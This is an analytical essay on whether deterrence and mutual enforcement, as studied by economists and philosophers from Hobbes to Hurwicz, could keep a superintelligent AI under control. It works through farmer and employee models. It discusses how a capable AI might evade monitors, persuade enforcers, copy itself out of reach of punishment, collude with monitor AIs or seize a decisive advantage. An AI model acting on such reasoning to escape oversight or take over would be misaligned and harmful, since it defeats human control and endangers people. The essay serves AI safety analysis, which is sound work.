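Carlsmith grants that a clever agent could find a plan that its scruples did not happen to cover, but he suspects that this may not be so hard to prevent in practice. Developers with good control over an AI's inhibitions could make it averse to lying, manipulation, hacking and anything else that humans would disapprove of at the time. Together, these aversions would rule out most such plans. This is a better reply to Arbital's example than adding one drug after another to a prohibited list. But developers would have to instil such broad aversions reliably, and if they could do that, they would already have solved much of the alignment problem.

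The mixture also suits agents that have to do useful work. Developers could lock a superintelligence in a box if they did not need it for anything, but using it means giving it options that affect the world. They also want it to do the work properly, and deterring an employee from theft does not stop her from sitting idle at her desk. Carlsmith therefore adds a requirement for getting good work out of an AI, that doing the task as its developers want should be the best non-rogue option from the AI's own point of view.

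Unlike the economics of crime, Carlsmith urges great caution about punishment, on both ethical and practical grounds. Punishment is a form of option control that makes failure worse for the AI. A developer who follows this advice has to rely more on making compliance attractive and on the AI's scruples. Defenders of the one-way constraint will find that uncomfortable, because the developer must accept that the AI has some chance of successfully going rogue and trust that it won't want to.

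### What the condition takes for granted

The deterrence condition describes when an agent can expect to lose more than it gains from an attempt, but it predicts behaviour only if the agent acts on that comparison. Becker points out that the theory does not assume perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation. This is a fair defence when the question is how thousands of people respond on average to a change in the law. Averages are less useful to a prison governor with one very dangerous inmate, because that inmate may attack a guard in a rage even when doing so is against his interests.

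Some agents comply because a profitable crime never occurs to them. Carlsmith distinguishes people who would reject embezzlement if they thought of it from a guiltless sociopath who hasn't noticed that robbing an elderly neighbour would pay. Both behave well for now, but the sociopath may think of the robbery later. Carlsmith worries more about the sociopath's kind of compliance, because safety would then depend on a superintelligent AI continuing to make mistakes.

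The condition also depends on the agent's own estimate of the odds. If the employee's real chance of success is 30% but she believes it is 75%, she will try. The company's safeguards then have to stop her directly, and they fail three times in ten. Her error can also help the company. Dummy cameras might convince her that her chance is 50% when it is really 80%, and she will leave the money alone until she finds out. Similarly, Thornley's agent that wrongly believes it cannot affect its shutdown button is safe only while it keeps that belief. Enforcers who rely on deterrence therefore need agents to know the real risks, and if those risks are small, they have to worry that agents will find out.

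Even well-informed agents can disagree about a gamble. The simple condition treats a 10% chance of losing $1,000 as equal to a 1% chance of losing $10,000. Becker shows that people who like risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to a proportionate increase in punishment, while people who dislike risk respond more to the increase in punishment. The American crime data that Becker cites suggest that most offenders like risk. An enforcer who knows nothing about an agent's attitude to risk cannot tell which change would deter it more.

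A bigger difficulty is that *L* measures what the agent minds losing, which may differ from what the enforcers take away. Suppose the employee plans to leave the country for good and doesn't care about her job or reputation there. If the company can't take away anything else she values, her threshold drops from 0.68 to 0.05. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon could be in a similar position if it cares about what happens afterwards, because it gains so little by complying. Very large prizes also lower the threshold. With $10 million to gain and the original $200,000 to lose, the employee's threshold is about 0.02. Enforcers can respond by keeping large prizes out of any one agent's reach, as a company does when it caps the payments that one employee can approve.

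Finally, the condition assumes that every failed attempt is sanctioned. The first employee might escape the sanction half the time, because nobody noticed the attempt or because she persuaded a manager to let it go. Her average loss from failing would then be $100,000, and her threshold would fall to about 0.53. An attempt with a 60% chance of success would now be worth making, though it wasn't before.

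Managers, police and judges live in the same world as the employee, so she can try to influence them to avoid the penalty, just as she can try to get past the lock. Sceptics can reply that bribing a judge is also an attempt at circumvention, with its own difficulties and risk of punishment. That is true as long as somebody is willing and able to punish the bribe, and she may be able to influence that person too.

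## The case that people can hold one another in check with no enforcer out of reach

If everyone who punishes wrongdoing needs somebody else to keep them honest, the chain of enforcers must end somewhere, and defenders of the one-way constraint would trust it only if it ended in something nobody can reach. Some sceptics reply that human societies have never had such a thing, because everyone, including the ruler, is within reach of other people. Yet some societies have kept order for centuries, and on this view they do it by having enforcers hold one another to the rules.

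### Why the few can govern the many

In "Of the First Principles of Government", an eighteenth-century essay included in the selection *On Government*, Hume finds nothing more surprising than how easily a few people govern many. He reasons that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion". He applies this even to military despots. A Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion".

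Hume uses "opinion" to mean mainly the beliefs that a government is useful, that its rulers have a right to power, and that people have a right to their property. Fear matters too, but he thinks it depends on what people already believe. A tyrant's own bodily force "can reach but a small way", so people fear him only because they expect others to carry out his orders.

This explains how one man can control people who could easily kill him, but it explains less well why an armed guard with a chance to rob the treasury doesn't. The guard's choice depends on what he expects everyone else to do next, and Hume had no formal way to work that out.

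### The regress of guardians

The economist Leonid Hurwicz took the title question of his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), from the Roman poet Juvenal, who suggested that a husband who puts his wife under guard cannot trust the guards either.

Hurwicz starts from the way economists design institutions. They list the moves each person may make and the outcome of each combination, then look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Hurwicz rejects some economists' claim that such an equilibrium enforces itself, because the designers have compared only the legal moves. A bidder in an auction may have nothing to gain from a different bid but a lot to gain from bribing the auctioneer. The usual argument for the claim also assumes that players cannot collude.

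He therefore places the designed rules inside a larger "true game", which contains every move people can make, legal or illegal. The auctioneer and the inspector who checks the auctioneer are players in it too. Enforcement succeeds if illegal moves are less attractive than legal ones.

Hurwicz finds several ways in which people can guard one another without an endless chain of guards. Juvenal's question of who will guard the guards seems to rule this out, because the chain never ends if every guard needs another guard, and Hurwicz remarks that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

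Sometimes a physical device enforces a rule. Some car parks have spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit, and some tribes in what is now Washington State used to leave offenders without a boat on an island too far out to swim back from. These come close to one-way constraints, and Hurwicz calls them "perhaps least important". Even the island punishment depends on people to row the offender out and not bring him back.

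He gives more weight to people he calls *intervenors*, who sympathise with the rules and have enough power, money or standing to discourage misconduct by the guardians below them. Honest judges are his main example. He thinks such people may be rare but that well-functioning societies try to put them in charge.

Self-interest can also end the chain. If corrupt police have corrupt supervisors who hold elected office, voters can vote the supervisors out. The police guard the voters, who in turn guard the police's supervisors. In another of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to their own. Senior judicial officials broke this up with a sting operation, which helped their careers and protected them from blame.

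The last way is to have the guards watch one another in a circle. Suppose Ann guards a treasure, Ben watches Ann, Carl watches Ben, and Ann watches Carl. Hurwicz says this works if being watched makes each guard honest. That is a big assumption, because the three could instead agree to share the treasure. He also accepts that some rules can't be enforced, and gives Prohibition as an example.

### Five equal farmers

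A small example shows when such a circle holds. Five farmers of equal strength live in a valley with no police. Each harvests 12 bushels of grain a season, and the rule is that nobody takes anyone else's. A thief can carry off 6 bushels. If someone steals, the other four must burn the thief's next crop, which takes each of them a bushel's worth of effort. A farmer who doesn't join in has also broken the rule, and the others burn that farmer's crop the season after. In any fight the larger side wins.

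Suppose a farmer expects the other four to follow these rules. A farmer who steals gains 6 bushels and loses 12, a net loss of 6. One who stays at home while the others punish a thief saves 1 bushel and loses 12, a net loss of 11. The thief is still punished, because three farmers outnumber one. The next season the other four, including the former thief, burn the crop of the farmer who stayed at home. Anyone who refuses to help burn it faces the same net loss of 11. So no farmer gains by deviating alone at any stage, and the five need no sixth person to enforce the rules.

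The farmers must care enough about the future, because a farmer who valued a bushel next season at less than half a bushel now would gain by stealing. They also must not know which season will be their last. If they all knew that a flood would end farming in the valley after a certain harvest, nobody would bother to punish anyone in that final season. Thefts in the season before would then go unpunished, and by the same reasoning so would all earlier ones.

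Two farmers who conspire still lose. If a thief pays a neighbour to stay at home, the pair gain 7 bushels between them but lose two crops, worth 24 bushels in total. Three conspirators can profit, because they outnumber the remaining two and can take both of their harvests. Each conspirator gets 8 bushels, or 7 after losses from the fight. They can do this every season, and the two victims are too weak to punish them.

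But a gang of three can be split. The victims are losing everything, so they could offer one member 10 bushels a season to change sides and still keep 14 between them. The other two members could make a counter-offer. Any gang can be outbid, but the old rule may not come back. Starting a gang is also risky, because if the expected allies stay loyal, the farmer who attacks faces four opponents alone.

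A defender of the one-way constraint could say that the other four farmers together are effectively out of reach for any one farmer. That is true as long as each farmer acts alone. But the defenders' own test was whether a much more capable agent would have almost no better chance of getting past the limit. A more persuasive farmer would be better at recruiting two allies, and a farmer who could beat the other four in a fight would not need allies.

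### How people settle on one set of rules

In *Fundamental theory of institutions*, a lecture in Hurwicz's honour, Myerson (2009) uses chess to explain the larger game. Either player could reach across the board and grab the other's king, but players rarely do because it would damage their reputation in the rest of their lives.

Hurwicz had considered a strict definition of enforcement, under which every illegal move is worse for the player than some legal one, whatever the others do. He doubted that this was reasonable, since a normally law-abiding person might not stay so when everyone else was breaking the law. Myerson therefore proposes a weaker definition. Let *c*₋ᵢ stand for any combination of legal moves by everyone except player *i*, and let *U*ᵢ measure how much player *i* likes the result. The rules are enforceable if, for every illegal move *d*ᵢ, the player has some legal move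 *c*ᵢ such that

*U*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ, *c*₋ᵢ) > *U*ᵢ(*d*ᵢ, *c*₋ᵢ).

A rule meets this definition if no one would gain by breaking it while everyone else obeys. The farmers' rule meets it, but so would many rules that a gang of three could overthrow, because the definition covers only people who break the rule alone.

The weaker definition also allows many different sets of rules to be enforceable among the same people. Myerson asks what stops someone from writing a rival to the US Constitution on a bigger piece of parchment and acting on it. Other people would treat this as treason because they all expect one another to uphold the existing document. A different document could have had the same support.

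People therefore need some way to settle on one set of rules. The economist Thomas Schelling called anything that draws everyone's attention to the same equilibrium a *focal point*. Myerson, in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, illustrates the idea with strangers who sit in a circle wearing name tags. Each writes one name. If they all write the same name, that person gets $200 and the others get $100 each. Otherwise nobody gets anything. Just before they write, someone walks in, puts a shiny crown on one player's head and leaves. The crown doesn't change the payments, but the players may well all write the wearer's name.

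A focal point only helps people choose among equilibria. If each player instead received $100 whenever anyone wrote that player's name, they would all write their own names and ignore the crown. Similarly, a constitution can coordinate officials who would each gain by upholding it if the others did, but it cannot make them act against their interests.

In the lecture, Myerson therefore asks what officials would gain by punishing offenders honestly. He uses a result from Becker and George Stigler that, to stay honest, an official must stand to lose rewards worth at least the profit from abusing the post divided by the chance of discovery. If the abuse would bring in $100,000 and the chance of discovery is 20%, the rewards must be worth at least $500,000. But a ruler who owes an official that much is tempted to convict the official on a false charge and sell the post to someone else.

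Myerson's solution is a court or council in which high officials witness how the ruler treats each of them. If the ruler cheats one, the rest stop believing his promises and begin to abuse their own powers or rebel. Since he holds power only through them, he has good reason to judge them fairly. The group has to be small enough for its members to follow one another's cases, and each must believe that an injustice to one would alarm all the others. Myerson suggests this is why members of ruling groups so often share family or old school ties.

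### Police and judges as players

The deterrence condition treated the penalty as a number that enforcers impose. The economist Kaushik Basu objects to this. In his keynote address *The Republic of Beliefs*, Basu (2018) gives the example of an entrepreneur who plans to mine coal at a cost *C* for a revenue *R*. If a new law bans mining, and the entrepreneur has a chance *p* of getting caught and paying a fine *F*, the expected profit drops from *R* − *C* to *R* − *C* − *pF*. But the law is only ink on paper, and the entrepreneur pays nothing unless an inspector and a judge choose to act. In *Why so many Indian laws look good on paper but languish*, an article for the Indian news site ThePrint, Basu complains that the traditional approach, on which the law itself changes the game, treats such officials as robots.

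Basu corrects this by adding the official to the game. In the table below, two citizens each choose whether to obey a rule, and an official chooses whether to fine those who break it. Where only one citizen obeys, that citizen's payoff comes first. The official's payoff always comes last.

| What the citizens do | Official ignores breaches | Official fines breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Both obey | 7, 7, 0 | 7, 7, 1 |
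| One obeys, one breaks the rule | 1, 8, 2 | 1, 6, 1 |
| Both break the rule | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

If the two citizens and the official all choose at the same time, the game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises. In one, both citizens obey and the official is ready to impose fines. A citizen who broke the rule would get 6 instead of 7, and an official who stopped fining would get 0 instead of 1. In the other, both citizens break the rule and the official ignores them. A citizen who obeyed would get 1 instead of 2, as would an official who started fining. A law does not change these payoffs and can only lead the three of them to expect the equilibrium in which the citizens obey.

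The lawful equilibrium is weaker than it looks, because once somebody has broken the rule, the official gets 2 by ignoring the breach and only 1 by imposing the fine. An official who could decide after a breach would ignore it every time, and citizens who foresaw this would break the rule. The official needs a further reason to impose the fine, such as a superior who dismisses lax officials, and the superior needs a reason to dismiss them. The farmers' rule gives people such a reason by treating any failure to punish as an offence.

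*Laws and Authority* (Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite, 2016) describes a tax system that works on the same principle. Suppose everyone acts as if a law required people to pay 12.27% of their income in tax. Judges send evaders to prison and jailors lock them up, while judges and jailors who refuse face a reprimand, dismissal or prison themselves. This behaviour is an equilibrium whether or not anyone ever passed the law. But the paper adds that physical strength limits what such expectations can do. A strong enough group can lock a person up, unless that person has the strength, weapons or allies to prevent it.

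### A boycott without officials

In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) try to explain why ordinary people would take part in punishment. They rule out the farmers' method of punishing those who fail to punish, because it is hard to explain why people would do this without already assuming the equilibrium. In their model, people punish because each expects to benefit if offenders fear punishment.

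The model has two buyers, A and B, and one seller. The buyers pay in advance, and the seller sometimes gets the chance to save money by delivering something other than what a buyer expected. Nobody can force the seller to behave, but a buyer can refuse to trade for one period. The first condition is that a boycott by one buyer is too weak to deter the seller, while a boycott by both is strong enough. With a price *P*, a cost of honest delivery *c*, and a discount factor *δ* that says how much a unit of profit next period is worth now, this means

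*δP* / (1 + *δ*) < *c* < 2*δP* / (1 + 2*δ*).

Suppose the price is $100, honest delivery costs the seller $55, and the discount factor *δ* is 0.9. Cheating saves the seller $55. Losing one buyer for a period costs $45 in profit, worth $40.50 now, so the seller cheats. Losing both buyers costs $90, worth $81 now, so the seller delivers honestly.

The buyers also have to agree on what counts as cheating, and each has private views about that. They can rely on a third party, such as a guild or a court, that judges whether conduct is wrongful but cannot punish it. Buyer A begins by boycotting the seller for two periods and announcing whose standard A is applying. If B joins in the second period, both buyers expect to boycott any later breach of that standard, and the seller expects it too.

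The other two conditions determine whether A will start and B will join. Each buyer asks how often the shared standard would condemn the deliveries that the buyer personally regards as wrongful. Call this share *r*. If a good delivery is worth *V* and the seller has a chance to cheat with probability *θ*, B joins when

*r* ≥ [(1 − *δ*) / *δ*] × [(1 − *θ*)*V* − *P*] / (*θV*).

Suppose a good delivery is worth $150 and the seller can cheat one time in five. Without any deterrence, B still gains $20 a period on average, so a one-period boycott costs B $20. B should join if the shared standard covers about 7% or more of the wrongs B cares about. A has to boycott for longer and cannot be sure that B will follow. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will, the standard needs to cover at least 31% of the wrongs A cares about. These low thresholds explain how people with quite different ideas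 of fairness could support the same law.

Afterwards each buyer keeps boycotting for fear that a single lapse would make the other stop. If A once fails to boycott a seller who has cheated B, B infers that the standard no longer suits A and never boycotts again. The seller then has nothing to fear from either of them. Hadfield and Weingast suspect that real groups could survive several such lapses, but they have not proved it.

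Each buyer has to predict the other's judgement, so the standard must be public, clear and stable, and whoever interprets it must be neutral. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) note that philosophers have long associated these features with the rule of law. They cite ancient Athens, medieval Iceland and gold-rush California as places that had legal order without a central force to impose it. In Iceland, the Law Speaker had the authority to resolve doubts about what the law was.

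These cases are good evidence that order doesn't need a state, but weaker evidence that it can restrain clever rule-breakers, because in the model everyone can see what the seller delivers. A seller who could hide bad deliveries, or pass them off as good, would not face a boycott. Hadfield and Weingast also accept that order may be impossible where people's views differ too much, bribery makes the rulings erratic, or transactions are too complex to classify consistently.

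### Bad rules and lost confidence

The threat that protects the farmers' grain could just as well protect a tyrant. Suppose the rule in the valley is that everyone must give half of each harvest to one farmer, who is no stronger than the rest. A farmer who refuses keeps 6 bushels but loses 12 when the others burn the crop. A farmer who helps someone refuse, by staying at home during the burning, saves 1 bushel but also loses 12. Four farmers acting together could easily end the arrangement, but each hands over the grain because refusing alone would leave them worse off.

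Basu sees this pattern in some of India's caste practices. He explains in ThePrint that people who do not believe in caste may still follow its rules for fear of ostracism, and those who ostracise offenders may do so for fear of being ostracised themselves. Mailath and colleagues give American examples in which people enforced something quite different from the written law. For a large part of the twentieth century, white people in much of the country could hang a black man for speaking his mind to a white man and expect no jury to convict them. During the Second World War, the courts, including the Supreme Court, let the government imprison Japanese Americans and seize their property despite the constitutional guarantee of due process.

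Mutual enforcement also does little to protect people whose help the enforcers do not need. Hadfield and Weingast imagine adding a peasant to their model as a third buyer, while two elite buyers can still deter the seller by themselves. The shared standard then need not condemn cheating the peasant. The controllers in such a system have to be among the people whose cooperation it depends on, because otherwise the order may hold without protecting them.

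Even a good order can break down without any change in strength or wealth. Suppose the farmers begin to doubt that the others will punish a breach. A farmer gains by stealing once he puts the chance of punishment below one half. But he still gains by joining in a punishment until he puts that chance below 1 in 12, because he gives up 1 bushel by joining and risks losing 12 by staying at home. Moderate doubt therefore tends to correct itself, because somebody steals, the others burn the crop, and confidence returns. If the doubt becomes severe enough, everyone stays at home, which confirms the doubt.

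Anyone who wants to bring the order down can therefore try to change people's expectations instead of fighting, much as the leaders of a coup try to convince soldiers that the old government is finished. This is hard, because convincing one farmer in private achieves little while that farmer still has to worry about the other three. For the same reason, many people can lose faith in an order while outwardly upholding it, so it is hard to tell from a long record of obedience how close the order is to collapse.

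## The case that institutions work only among rough equals

The farmers' rule holds because any four of them can defeat the fifth. Some writers think every human institution relies on something similar. On their view, courts, armies and councils can hold people to rules because nobody is strong or clever enough to defeat everyone else, so we can learn little from these institutions' success about an agent that could.

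### Old arguments from equality

The view descends from Hobbes's argument in *Leviathan* that nature has made people roughly equal. Some are stronger or quicker than others, but even the weakest "has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He thinks minds are more equal still, because good judgement comes from experience, which everyone gains at about the same rate. Because of this equality, two people who want the same thing can each hope to get it, so each has reason to fear the other and attack first. Since nobody is safe, everyone has reason to set up a common power that keeps them all in awe.

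Hobbes allows two exceptions that matter more for AI than they did for his contemporaries. When he compares people's minds, he sets aside the arts "grounded upon words", and especially science, which he says very few people have. In a later chapter, *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, he considers a man whose power nobody could resist. Such a man would have had no reason to agree to a common power and could have ruled everyone else as he saw fit. Hobbes is explaining God's right to rule, but the exception means that his whole argument depends on no human having that much power.

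Hume's essay on government explained why a few rulers need the good opinion of the many. In *Of Justice*, he imagines a case in which the strong would not need it. He supposes that we live among a rational species so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. Hume thinks we ought to treat these creatures gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own no property. They would have to hand over anything we wanted at once. He says this relationship could not be called a society, because society "supposes a degree of equality".

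Baier (1980) points out in *Hume on Resentment* that Hume's earlier *Treatise* lacked this condition and made justice depend only on moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness. The equality he added concerns the power to make others feel one's resentment. People can therefore be poorer, weaker and less educated than their neighbours and still meet the condition, provided they can impose consequences on anyone who mistreats them.

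The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied these ideas to law. His chapter *Laws and Morals*, in *The Concept of Law*, lists five facts that explain why every legal system has rules about violence, property and promises. People are vulnerable to attack, they are approximately equal, their altruism is limited, their resources are scarce, and their understanding and willpower are limited. By "approximate equality" he means that no individual is powerful enough to dominate the others for more than a short period without cooperation.

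These facts could change. In an earlier article, *Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), Hart imagines people who have impenetrable shells, like giant land crabs, and extract their food from the air. Nobody could wound or starve anyone else. Rules against violence and theft would no longer be so basic that a legal system without them would be pointless.

### From why rules arise to whether they hold

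These arguments mainly concern why beings like us have rules and what we owe one another, so they need some adapting before they apply to control. If everybody had a shell, nobody would need a rule against violence. A powerful AI would be more like a single crab among ordinary people, who would still need the rule but could no longer enforce it on the crab.

Hume's example has the same kind of power imbalance, but he asks what the strong owe the weak, and people facing a superintelligence would be the weak. In his example, only the kindness of the strong protects the weak species. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, finds this protection insufficient. People can feel for any creature that suffers, but they rarely act on the feeling outside their own circle, and Hume mostly treats such acts as admirable rather than compulsory. Unlike Hume's creatures,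 AI developers can try to shape the stronger party's motives before it becomes stronger.

A very strong agent might not break our rules even if it has no selfish reason to accept them. Someone who grew up among equals and then gained irresistible power, for example, might still keep promises out of habit or conviction. The claim about control therefore also needs the premise that the agent wants something the rules forbid.

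Hart himself takes much of the step from rules to control. Later in the chapter, he says that approximate equality is also crucial for organised sanctions to work. Normally, the people willing to uphold the law are stronger than any likely combination of wrongdoers. If some people were vastly more powerful than others and did not depend on their restraint, the wrongdoers might be stronger. Attempts to punish them would then fail and be at least as dangerous as leaving them alone. Hart expects the weak would submit to the strong on the best terms they could get, and live under the "protection" of rival strongmen.

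In this version of the argument, equality between individuals matters because it lets a group of enforcers overpower any one person. The enforcers don't have to be equal to the people they control. A police force is far stronger than a burglar, and that makes its job easier. Control breaks down only when the controlled party is stronger than everyone who would act against it combined.

The rough equality Hart describes also holds only between individuals. Groups have dominated other groups for long periods, and *Separation of Law and Morals* mentions legal systems that could deny a large slave population any protection from violence and theft. Thousands of copies of an AI could similarly dominate people by working together, even if no single copy were overwhelmingly strong.

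### One farmer as strong as five

The example of the valley with no police can help show where institutions stop working. Suppose everything stays the same except that one farmer now has a strength of 5, the other four have a strength of 1 each, and the stronger side wins any fight.

When all five were equal, a thief gained 6 bushels and lost 12. The strong farmer gains 6 and loses nothing, because the other four have a combined strength of only 4 and cannot reach his crop. The rule against staying at home does not help them. Any three can still punish a fourth who refuses to join in, so all four might march out together, but they would lose.

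The strong farmer has little reason to stop at 6 bushels. If he demands half of every neighbour's harvest, he collects 24 bushels a season and ends up with 36, while each of them keeps 6. The outcome resembles the earlier tyranny, but that tyrant was no stronger than his neighbours and would have fallen as soon as the four agreed to act together. The strong farmer would stay in power even if they all agreed and trusted one another completely. They cannot make him leave them enough to live on, though he may do so because he wants grain next year too.

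Punishment can fail to deter theft well before one farmer is strong enough to beat the other four. Suppose each of the four has an 80% chance of turning up to punish a theft, and they decide independently. Any two of them can beat a thief of strength 1, so punishment succeeds 97% of the time. Beating a thief of strength 2 takes three of them, which lowers the chance to 82%. Against a thief of strength 3, three could only manage a draw, so all four have to come, and the chance drops to 41%. Theft is worthwhile whenever the chance of punishment is below one half, so a farmer of strength 3 can gain by stealing from his neighbours, even though they would beat him if they all turned up.

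Such a farmer would also find it easier to build a gang. A farmer of ordinary strength needs two accomplices to defeat the remaining two. A farmer of strength 3 needs only one, and any of the other four will do. He can ask them one after another, so the old rule survives only if all four refuse.

Hobbes anticipated much of this. He says no fixed number of people is enough for security, because the number needed depends on "comparison with the enemy we fear". He adds that even a great multitude gets no protection if its members each follow their own judgement, because they hinder one another and a few people who agree can subdue them. If the valley had twenty ordinary farmers, fourteen could stay at home and the other six would still defeat a farmer of strength 5. Adding people to the enforcing side therefore makes it both stronger and less dependent on any one member.

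### The deterrence condition, one term at a time

The game treats strength as a single number, whereas the deterrence condition separates several ways an agent might be hard to control. The employee who could divert *G* = $100,000 does better to comply if her chance of success is below (*c* + *L*) / (*G* + *L*), where *L* is her loss if she fails and *c* is the cost of preparation. With *L* = $200,000 and *c* = $5,000, that threshold was 0.68. The table changes one factor at a time.

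| Change to the employee's situation | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.68 |
| The attempt costs her nothing (*c* = 0) | 0.67 |
| Enforcers punish only one failed attempt in ten | 0.21 |
| She has nothing to lose by failing (*L* = 0) | 0.05 |
| The prize is $10 million | 0.02 |

The cost of the attempt hardly matters here because it adds only $5,000 to a $200,000 loss. Even doubling it would raise the threshold only to 0.70. If she had nothing to lose, that cost would be the only deterrent left, and doubling it would double the threshold from 0.05 to 0.10. As long as the sanction is large, detection and punishment provide most of the deterrence. Both depend on other people, whom the employee may be able to deceive or win over.

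Her actual chance of success determines whether she is above or below the threshold, though it isn't used to calculate the threshold itself. At 95%, her expected gain is $95,000 and her expected loss is $15,000, so the attempt is worth $80,000 to her on average. To deter her again, the company would have to raise her loss from failing to more than $1.8 million. At 99%, the loss would have to exceed $9.4 million, and few people have that much to lose. A penalty affects her decision only to the extent that she might fail, so the required penalty rises steeply as failure becomes unlikely.

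A more capable employee would probably change several terms at once. Suppose she starts with a 30% chance of success, which makes an attempt worth minus $115,000. If her chance of success and the prize both double, and the sanction and the cost both halve, the threshold falls to 34% while her chance of success rises to 60%. The attempt is now worth $77,500, although any one of these changes would have left her better off complying. A company that tested its safeguards against each change separately would wrongly conclude that it was safe. Rost worries that separate checks begin to fail together when the capability gap is very large, and this example shows a similar problem, though nothing in it breaks down suddenly.

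### How greater capability changes the terms

Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion or manipulation, and strategy in business, war or politics. Hobbes excluded several of these skills, those based on words and science, when he called people's minds equal. The systems also make plans and understand fairly accurately what they could do with power over humans.

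Skill at engineering raises *p*, because the agent can find routes that nobody has tested. Concealment also raises *p*, and it reduces the expected sanction, since enforcers cannot punish an attempt they never notice or cannot trace. Speed reduces the time and effort each attempt takes, and it can let an agent finish before anyone reacts.

Persuasion works on the enforcers themselves. Hume thinks that men, if they stayed united, would be strong enough to keep women in subjection everywhere, but that women can usually break up this "confederacy" through charm and persuasion. Whether or not Hume is right about the history, an agent that can win over some of its opponents does not have to be stronger than all of them, because each convert weakens the other side and strengthens the agent's.

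An agent may also be immune to punishment. *Separation of Law and Morals* gives an extreme example, in which people have impenetrable shells. The employee has one body and one career, so the company and the courts have something to take away. An AI that has copied itself to other computers may lose little when its developers delete one copy. Hart describes a different kind of immunity when he says that rules would be impossible among devils who were ready to destroy regardless of the harm to themselves. Enforcers could hurt these devils, but the threat of being hurt would not deter them.

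Greater ability can also discourage rule-breaking, because a talented employee often has a better job to lose. Suppose the employee's honest career is worth $50,000 more to her than before, and she would have to give it up even after a successful theft. Her gain from stealing falls to $50,000 and her loss from failing rises to $250,000, so theft pays only if its probability of success is above about 0.83. She may also judge the odds more accurately and so avoid a hopeless attempt that a less capable colleague would make. Greater ability undermines deterrence only if it improves an agent's prospects from breaking the rules more than its prospects from keeping them.

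### A prize that puts an end to punishment

Some prizes affect the threat of punishment as well as *G*. In *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, Hobbes says that people will keep their agreements only under threat of a punishment "greater than the benefit they expect" from breaking them, which is a rough version of the deterrence condition. A character he calls the Fool objects that breaking an agreement must sometimes be reasonable, especially when the prize, such as a kingdom, is so great that the winner can ignore "the power of other men". The winner need not fear punishment, because the people who would have punished him no longer can.

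Hobbes replies that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and that succeeding by luck would not make the attempt reasonable. He adds that nobody can survive by his own strength or wit without allies, and allies will not knowingly keep a person who thinks it reasonable to cheat them. He also argues that even a successful usurper teaches others to seize power in the same way.

These are good answers to a human rebel, but they all depend on rough equality. An agent with a 99% chance of success can reasonably expect to win. If it can defend itself alone, it does not need allies who trust it, and if it stays far ahead of everyone else, it need not worry about imitators. Hobbes concedes this when he makes an exception for irresistible power.

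An agent could also be strong enough to win a fight and still need people afterwards. Hart's warning concerns people who are both vastly more powerful than others and "not dependent on their forbearance". The farmer of strength 5 can take his neighbours' grain, but if only one of them knows how to mend a plough, that neighbour can hurt him by refusing. An AI that relied on people to run power stations and repair computers would have a similar weakness. It could threaten or deceive those people, but it would have to keep them working. They could therefore punish it by refusing to work, without having to win a fight, at least until it could replace them.

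### Decisive advantage and global vulnerability

Writers on AI risk usually call the extreme case a *decisive strategic advantage*. Carlsmith takes the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it as technological and other advantages sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". If an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways, neither the risk of failure nor its inhibitions would hold it back much. It would then take over if it saw even a slight benefit over its best alternative. Carlsmith mentions Bostrom's example of an AI whose task is to make a single paperclip, and which takes over the world to be extra sure that it has made one.

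Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would have this kind of advantage if AI capabilities rose extremely fast, but he doubts that it is inevitable. Many somewhat weaker AIs would already exist when it arrived. Its developers could have used them to improve their security and test their monitoring, and could keep using them to watch the new system. Rival companies might also be close behind. He is unsure how great an advantage a superintelligence would have over large numbers of fast, easily copied AIs only somewhat better than humans.

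Part of the disagreement is about how a lead grows. In a very simple model, each company's AI improves faster and faster, so even a small lead eventually becomes enormous. Carlsmith does not think this model holds once real-world factors are included. He also suggests that a barely superintelligent system might lack a decisive advantage if its developers kept it from improving itself. But his best guess is that even this system could easily hack its way out of the best containment people could build when he wrote.

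Carlsmith is more pessimistic about a broader set of situations that he calls *global vulnerability conditions*. In these, humanity keeps its power only because people restrict what AIs can do, because AIs with a real chance of seizing power choose not to, or through some mixture of the two. He thinks the default path to superintelligence leads to such a condition.

Vulnerability does not make a takeover certain. Carlsmith argues that an AI with a 1% chance of taking over the world might have no interest in trying if it would have to lie, steal and murder to do it. Under the deterrence condition, threats are almost useless when *p* is close to one, but sanctions and attractive alternatives can still affect the decision when it is 1% or 20%. The prize is now enormous, however, which lowers the threshold, and people might not recover from a single mistake about where it lies.

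### Other AIs on the enforcers' side

If control depends on the combined strength of the enforcers, powerful AIs could be among them. Suppose a second farmer of strength 5 moves into the valley. If either strong farmer steals, the other can join the four ordinary farmers, giving them a combined strength of 9 against 5, so the old rule can hold again. But the ordinary farmers cannot punish either strong farmer without the other's help. If the two strong farmers join forces, they have a strength of 10 against 4. The four also lose if each strong farmer starts stealing and leaves the other alone.

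Carlsmith draws the same distinction between coordinated and uncoordinated power-seeking. AIs coordinate if, for example, one assigned to monitor another approves actions it recognises as dangerous. Uncoordinated power-seeking could happen if one company's AI went rogue, people asked a second company's AI to help stop it, and the second AI then went rogue for its own reasons.

Neither outcome is automatic. To coordinate, AIs must be able to communicate or predict one another's behaviour, and each must expect to do better by joining the plot than by continuing to work with humans. Carlsmith asks why a large group of people doesn't band together and steal one man's possessions. Ethics and the law are part of the answer, but the group would also be hard to organise, each member's share would be small, and there would be no special reason to pick that man. AIs from companies with different training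 methods are less likely to go wrong together than copies of one model, so a varied group of AI enforcers should be safer than a uniform one.

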